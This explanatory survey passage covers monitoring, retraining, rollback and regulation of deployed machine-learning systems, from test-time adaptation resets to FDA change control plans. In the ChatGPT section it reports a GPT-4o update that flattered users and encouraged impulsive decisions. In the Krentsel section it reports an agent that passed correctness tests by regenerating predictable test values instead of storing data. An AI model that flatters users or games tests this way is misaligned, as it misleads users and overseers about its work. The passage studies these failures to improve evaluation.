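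Of these studies, Chen and Arditi's comes closest to the full loop. They predicted a type of failure, measured it, tried two repairs and kept an unrepaired model for comparison, but didn't state in advance how large the failure would be. Fine-tuning is a single extra round of training, so none of these studies involves continual learning in the strict sense. Over many rounds of fine-tuning, engineers would also have to check that a vector extracted at the start still measured the same trait.

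### Models that adapt while in use

Some image classifiers keep adjusting their weights after release to cope with blur, noise or other conditions their training did not cover. The new images have no labels, so the model trains on its own predictions, usually by making them more confident. A confident mistake then makes the same mistake more likely. Over a long stream of images, the model may end up putting every image into a few classes, which researchers call collapse.

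Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, detect collapse from the spread of predictions in each batch. They average the model's raw outputs over the batch, turn the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$ for each class *c*, and calculate the concentration:

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$$

This measure is the entropy with its sign reversed. For a model that sorts fruit into apples, pears and plums, an even spread gives −1.10, while 98% apples and 1% each of the others gives −0.11. Averaging the raw outputs before converting them to probabilities gives more weight to confident predictions, which drive collapse. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, the trigger failed and accuracy on the hardest test was 0.69%.

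The method keeps a running average $\bar C$ of past concentrations and triggers a reset when the latest value exceeds it. The average starts at a deliberately high value, and returns there after each reset, so that the next reset doesn't come too soon. The size of the excess determines what share of the layers to reset:

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$$

The reset restores a share of the network's layers to their weights from before deployment, starting at the output end, where label errors do damage first. In a 15-layer network, a share of 0.5 means restoring the last 8 layers. A penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation then helps the network recover useful knowledge that the reset erased.

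The main comparison was with RDumb, which resets the whole network at fixed intervals. Each method ran on top of existing ways of adapting, including ETA and ROID, on photographs whose distortions gradually changed from one kind to another. In the last row, each distortion lasted for an unpredictable time, and the results come from a single random seed.

| Adaptation method and test | No added resets | Periodic resets | Triggered resets |
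|---|---|---|---|
| ETA, easy | 43.2% | 49.5% | 51.2% |
| ETA, hard | 0.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| ROID, easy | 49.9% | 49.7% | 51.4% |
| ROID, hard | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| ROID, hard, irregular changes | 16.5% | 16.0% | 21.6% |

Triggered resets did best in every row, and their lead was largest on the hard tests. The paper's headline 44% improvement is the rise from 15.4% to 22.2%, or 6.8 percentage points. When changes were irregular, periodic resets did slightly worse than no resets. But with a third adaptation method, EATA, triggered resets were about one point less accurate than ReservoirTTA, a 2025 rival, on the easy and medium tests.

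The table also combines the effects of several changes, since the new method changes both when it resets layers and which ones it resets. Lim and colleagues tested these changes separately on one version of the hard test, where the full method reached 21.4%. Replacing the trigger with a reset every 20,000 steps lowered this to 17.2%, and keeping the trigger but resetting every layer lowered it to 16.0%. Choosing which layers to reset therefore mattered at least as much as choosing when to reset them. They report only one fixed interval, and a better one might have narrowed the gap between fixed-interval and triggered resets. In the 2024 study described earlier, triggered resets only matched periodic resets that used the best interval.

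Partial resets also let the model build on what it had learned. When the model went through the same four distortions 20 times, its accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last with triggered resets, but only from 35.6% to 35.8% with periodic resets.

The evidence that the trigger detects collapse is weaker than the evidence that it helps. On the hard test, concentration and accuracy had a correlation of -0.88, so accuracy tended to be lower when concentration was higher. But this compares the two at the same time and doesn't test whether high concentration gives advance warning of collapse. High concentration can also come from a skewed batch rather than collapse, for example when a shed receives a crate of only apples. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is still useful then, because such a batch gives the model biased training signals. When they lowered the threshold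 in one experiment, needless resets became more common and accuracy improved.

That is good news for an operator worried about false alarms, but it means that better accuracy after a reset doesn't prove that collapse was coming. The loop measures and intervenes without making a forecast that anyone could score. The benchmark provides the correct labels for checking accuracy afterwards, but in real use an operator would have to label a sample of the images.

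## Loops around deployed systems

Once a system serves users, its operators know less about it and have more to lose from a change. Suppose the packing shed's network now prints a sell-by date on every crate. The staff find out how long the fruit kept only weeks later, and only for crates that somebody checks. If they rent the network from a supplier, they can't count its dormant units or copy its weights, so they have to work from its inputs, answers and complaints from users. A repair now changes the dates that shops see, so the staff need to test it before every shop depends on it and keep the old version ready in case it fails.

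### Noticing drift when the labels are late

Drift is a change in the data that a deployed model meets. Some methods look for it in the inputs alone, which need no labels. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system that runs a weekly cycle and compares incoming sensor readings with the training data. One of its measures, the population stability index, sorts the readings into bands and compares the shares:

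$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of the training data in band *i*, and $a_i$ is the share of the new data in that band. If the shed's fruit used to be 20% soft, 50% medium and 30% firm, and is now 40%, 40% and 20%, the index is 0.20. The system's other measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is also 0.20 here, because the share of soft fruit has risen from 20% to 40%.

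Neither measure shows whether the network's answers are wrong. If the shed installs a better cold store, the same plum keeps longer. The inputs look the same as before, so both measures stay at 0 while every printed date becomes too early. Conversely, a flood of soft fruit raises both measures even if the network's dates for soft fruit are accurate.

Operators have to track errors to detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. ADWIN, a standard detector, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its error rate differs significantly from that of the newer part. But if labels arrive three weeks late, the detector measures how the network performed three weeks ago. The maintenance procedure in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs calculations that need labels only up to the latest labelled example, but checks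 each input as it arrives.

The input checks are meant to catch faults that resemble drift. A jammed firmness sensor raises the error rate, as drift does, and retraining would fit the network to the broken sensor. The checks look for missing values, frozen readings, and averages or variances far from their usual level. They also measure the typical jump from one reading to the next, because randomly resampled readings can keep their average and spread but lose their natural order. When the checks flag an example as corrupt, the model still has to answer it, but the drift detector ignores it.

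### When to retrain

The simplest policy retrains whenever the detector fires. The factory system also retrains after someone replaces a tool or services a machine, and when enough new data has built up. Sadeghian and colleagues use a more cautious procedure, which retrains after the detector fires only if at least 70% of the examples in the training window have labels and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If either condition is not met, the procedure alerts a person and leaves the model in service.

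Caution takes time. The length of a full cycle, counted in examples from the start of the drift, is roughly

$$L \approx \max(L_D,\; \tau + \theta W) + \Big(\tau + \frac{W_1}{p}\Big) + (\tau + W_2)$$

Here $L_D$ is the detection delay, τ the label delay, *W* the training window and θ the share of that window that needs labels. The last two terms cover a two-stage trial, which needs $W_1$ labelled examples while the new model gets a share *p* of the traffic, then $W_2$ more when it gets all of it. In the experiments, labels arrived 800 examples late and the window held 2,700, so retraining could begin after about 2,690 examples. The trial took another 3,700, for a total of 6,390, so the system never catches up if the world changes every 5,000 examples.

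Updating less often also saves money. In a test on forecasting demand for cloud computers, *AdaptLSTM* (2026) reports that selective updates captured 54% of the gain from constant updating at 20% of the cost. With more severe drift, they captured 96%. Whether the savings justify losing the other 46% under milder drift depends on how much forecasting errors cost, which drift detectors don't measure.

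### A trial beside the live version

Engineers have two common ways to test a new version before relying on it. In a canary release, the new version answers a small share of real requests. In a shadow test, a version runs in the background and nobody sees its answers. Sadeghian and colleagues combine the two. The new model first answers 20% of requests, until 300 of its answers have labels. If it performs well enough, it answers all requests for another 600 labelled examples, while the old model runs in the shadow as the unrepaired copy.

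The final decision uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two models was right:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}}$$

Suppose the new model alone was right on 40 examples and the old model alone on 30. Then *z* is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so the new model stays in place. If those counts were 35 and 30, *z* would be 0.62 and the old model would be restored. The threshold is lenient, since a new model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

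The procedure can roll back earlier if the new model falls too far behind the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted inputs. Before the labels arrive, it aborts a trial for disagreement between the models only if the new model also gives the same answer every time while the old one's answers still vary. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the new model is wrong, because after an abrupt change a correct new model may disagree with the outdated one on almost everything.

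How long retraining is blocked after a rollback depends on the cause. If corrupted inputs caused the rollback, the procedure blocks retraining until 200 clean examples have arrived in a row or a time limit expires. If a poor new model caused it, the procedure blocks retraining for a set period, but lifts the block early if accuracy falls severely.

Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that the full procedure would do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere. They tested it on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five made by altering real ones. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action it took. The penalty for an alert was a twentieth of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was a fifth. The table shows four of the streams, with the penalty for retraining set equal to one wrong prediction.

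| Stream | Never retrain | Retrain on a schedule | Retrain on detection | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Insects, recurring changes | 78,499 | 245,533 | 219,997 | 200,903 |
| Flights, corrupted inputs | 291,319 | 313,040 | 314,664 | 291,868 |

When one retraining counted as much as one error, simple retraining scored highest on every stream, apart from ties on one where little changed. This is hardly surprising, because a policy should retrain constantly under that weighting. When one retraining counted as much as 100 errors, the full procedure beat detection-triggered retraining on five streams and scheduled retraining on six. Before any real change had happened, it also retrained only an eighth to a third as often as detection-triggered retraining did.

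The evidence for the trial itself is poor. At the low price, removing the trial raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, probably because the trial delays good updates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues then ran a stream designed to show the value of rollback, with corruption subtle enough to get past the input checks. The system did roll back updates, but simple retraining still scored higher. Every error counts equally in these scores, so an operator who fears one disastrous release more than thousands of small mistakes might still want a trial.

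*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that retraining a whole model overwrites every weight, so changing one skill can affect all the others. It recommends running automated tests of the full system against a frozen baseline and keeping the old checkpoint in case a rollback is needed.

### Twenty-five product configurations at Bosch

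A factory can add new products while still making the old ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that support maintenance decisions at Bosch, using real data on 25 product configurations over five years. A model has to learn from each new configuration without getting worse on those still in production. The machines produce so much sensor data that keeping it all and retraining on it is often infeasible.

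The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which generally means training a model to work reliably under both average and unfavourable conditions. The baselines included plain fine-tuning on new data, online learning, adapting a model to a new domain, and using a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

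The study is evidence for the intervention step, and a later measurement checked the result. It is more useful than an accuracy score on shuffled digits because its comparison includes the cost of mistakes. The models predict when maintenance is due, but the study did not test whether anyone could predict failures of the models themselves. Its cost indicator also does not directly measure money saved in a factory.

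Updates to language-model agents can also bring back old failures. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed feedback from a deployed agent in four successive 15-day periods of 210 cases each, and revised the agent after every period. One version kept the cases that earlier revisions had fixed and tested each new revision on them. Without those stored cases, the pass rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 over the four rounds. Keeping them did not noticeably slow learning from new cases.

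### An evaluation that overturned its own results

It may never become clear whether a business report was right, so the team behind SharpInsight, an agent that analyses businesses for Chinese-speaking users, had to infer its quality from logs and from what users did next. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* covers 8,537 of the agent's turns with 1,136 users. The team used fixed rules to search all the logs for failures, such as answers that never arrived. For a sample of 107 sessions, a language model also answered narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report contradicted itself, and a second model answered the same questions independently.

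The team kept a question only if the two models agreed well enough, as measured by

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each model flags 10% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a κ of only 0.44, below the team's minimum of 0.60.

Several metrics failed. When asked whether the agent had overclaimed, one model flagged 53 cases and the other 15, for a κ of 0.21. After the team retired the unreliable questions, the number of sessions flagged for breaking the agent's instructions fell from 63 to 14. Two metrics just below the minimum, at 0.599 and 0.596, passed by rounding. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, so the team's next step is a set of answers checked by people.

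The team also withdrew its conclusion that long reports were the worst of the agent's three kinds of answer, because the ranking changed with the method and the model used to judge the answers. A separate audit then found that, to save money, the evaluation had given the judging models only about 6% of the text of a typical long report. Giving them the full text of 20 long reports revealed a serious fault that the first round had almost entirely missed. The share of reports free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%, and the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

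The team had also counted it as a good sign when users came back within seven days, but 79.1% came back after a failure and only 60.4% after a success. Many were returning to repeat the same request. Once the team stopped counting repeated requests, the figures were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success. The margins of error overlap, and part of the reversal follows from the new definition.

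Judged against the language model's answers, the rules for detecting failures had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33. Every failure they flagged was also a failure in those answers, but they missed two thirds of the failures there. The rules flagged 3.6% of turns as failures. If they missed the same share in all the traffic, the true figure would be about 11%.

The team then designed a test that every new version must pass, and tried it on old logs. It split the users at random into two halves thousands of times, so that any reported difference was a false alarm. Treating each turn as independent produced at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift an average. Grouping turns by user and recalibrating the thresholds cut this to 4.5%, but the improved test was rather insensitive. The failure rate would have to rise by 3.2 percentage points, to almost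 double its usual level, for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

The evaluation led to three proposed repairs, each with a metric to judge it by. One is to ask for clarification when someone types only one or two characters, before writing a report of over ten thousand characters. The case tests the measuring step thoroughly, but the repairs are untested because none is live yet.

### The update that flattered users

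A misleading signal from users affected ChatGPT on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

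OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each seemed helpful alone but did harm together. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A trial that measures whether users like the new version can't detect this fault, because users often like the flattery.

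By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to measure sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the scores are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some versions early.

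*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to classify such failures. In one example, an AI agent made a data storage program six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that the program must keep whatever its users give it. The paper calls this a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have specified. A model gap is a difference between assumed and real conditions, such as test data being more predictable than real data. An evaluation gap occurs when the requirement exists but the tests don't enforce it.

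The ChatGPT case looks mostly like an evaluation gap, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. A new test can narrow that gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that the other two gaps can never be certified as closed in a changing world, and that operators therefore need an outer loop that uses evidence from deployment to revise the requirements and the tests. OpenAI's changes after the incident followed this pattern.

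### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

OpenAI could release an update without a regulator's approval and withdraw it within days. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to return to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This suits a product that stays the same, but it is slow for software meant to improve with new data. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer specify future changes in its original application and then make them without applying again. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the plan as the decisive US instrument for adaptive systems.

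The FDA published draft recommendations for such plans in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) recounts. The current version dates from 2025 and appears in the references of *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It asks for three things:

- **A description of the changes:** what the manufacturer intends to modify, and whether updates will be automatic or manual, and the same everywhere or different at each site.
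- **A protocol for making them:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update.
- **An impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks.

A maker of software that finds lung nodules might state in its plan that it will retrain the software every six months on scans from new hospitals, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a sealed test set. Switching to a different disease would need a new application. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, acceptable changes include support for new scanners, retraining, a different model architecture and slight adjustments to the intended use.

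A plan thus fixes the intervention and the test before anyone sees the result, much as Hofmann and Mäder did for their experiments. It requires less prediction, because a manufacturer has to assess what could go wrong but not forecast when the present version will fail. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) also objects that FDA guidance doesn't specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time, though the FDA documents it cites are from 2021 and 2023, before the final version.

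Continuous learning seems to be rare in approved devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that over 1,250 AI devices have been authorised and that most use fixed algorithms. It is unclear how many of the rest keep learning while in use. Having a plan does not show that a device keeps learning, because a manufacturer can also use one to release a single retrained, frozen version each year.

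### Two proposals for the whole loop

Medical plans cover one product and a short list of changes. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose something far broader, a monitor that would estimate and limit the risk of any AI system for as long as it is in use. They define risk as the expected harm over all possible outcomes ω:

$$R = \sum_\omega L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

An outcome with a harm *L* of 100 and a probability *p* of 1% contributes 1 to the risk. The monitor can't observe these quantities directly. It predicts how the system will next interact with its surroundings, measures how far the prediction was off, and attributes persistent errors to the system's data, hardware or model. It then updates its estimates and adjusts how the system uses the suspected component. This cycle closely resembles measuring, intervening and predicting, with prediction error as the main diagnostic.

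Each component has a risk budget, and the monitor is meant to keep the total risk within the sum of the budgets. That criterion alone would allow one component to exceed its budget. With budgets of 2 for data, 1 for hardware and 3 for the model, risks of 4, 0.5 and 1 would pass, because they total 5.5 and the budgets total 6. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is at fault, and that someone still has to decide how to score harm.

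Their evidence is a set of theorems and an illustrative example. The theorems cover properties such as how quickly the monitor detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm, each under stated assumptions. The example can show only how the calculation works, so finding out whether a real system meets those assumptions would require testing it.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from how companies already use language models. A company typically takes a general model, trains it for an industry such as law or medicine, and then adapts it for a particular product. When the developer releases a better general model, the company can keep the old one and accept its limits, or switch and redo much of its own training.

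Jiang and colleagues propose a cycle in which monitoring must justify each update, the same tests apply to every version, and a release goes ahead only if the risk of losing old skills is acceptable and a rollback is ready. A log records what changed, why, who approved it and what effect it had. They also want companies to measure a model's remaining capacity to learn, not just its current scores. Companies would keep their training data, tests and add-on weights in portable forms so they can switch more easily to the next general model.

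Their survey includes a practical blueprint and draws on a review of more than 20 industrial language models in coding, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law. The parts of the cycle varied widely in maturity, and companies had rarely combined them into an update process that others could reuse.
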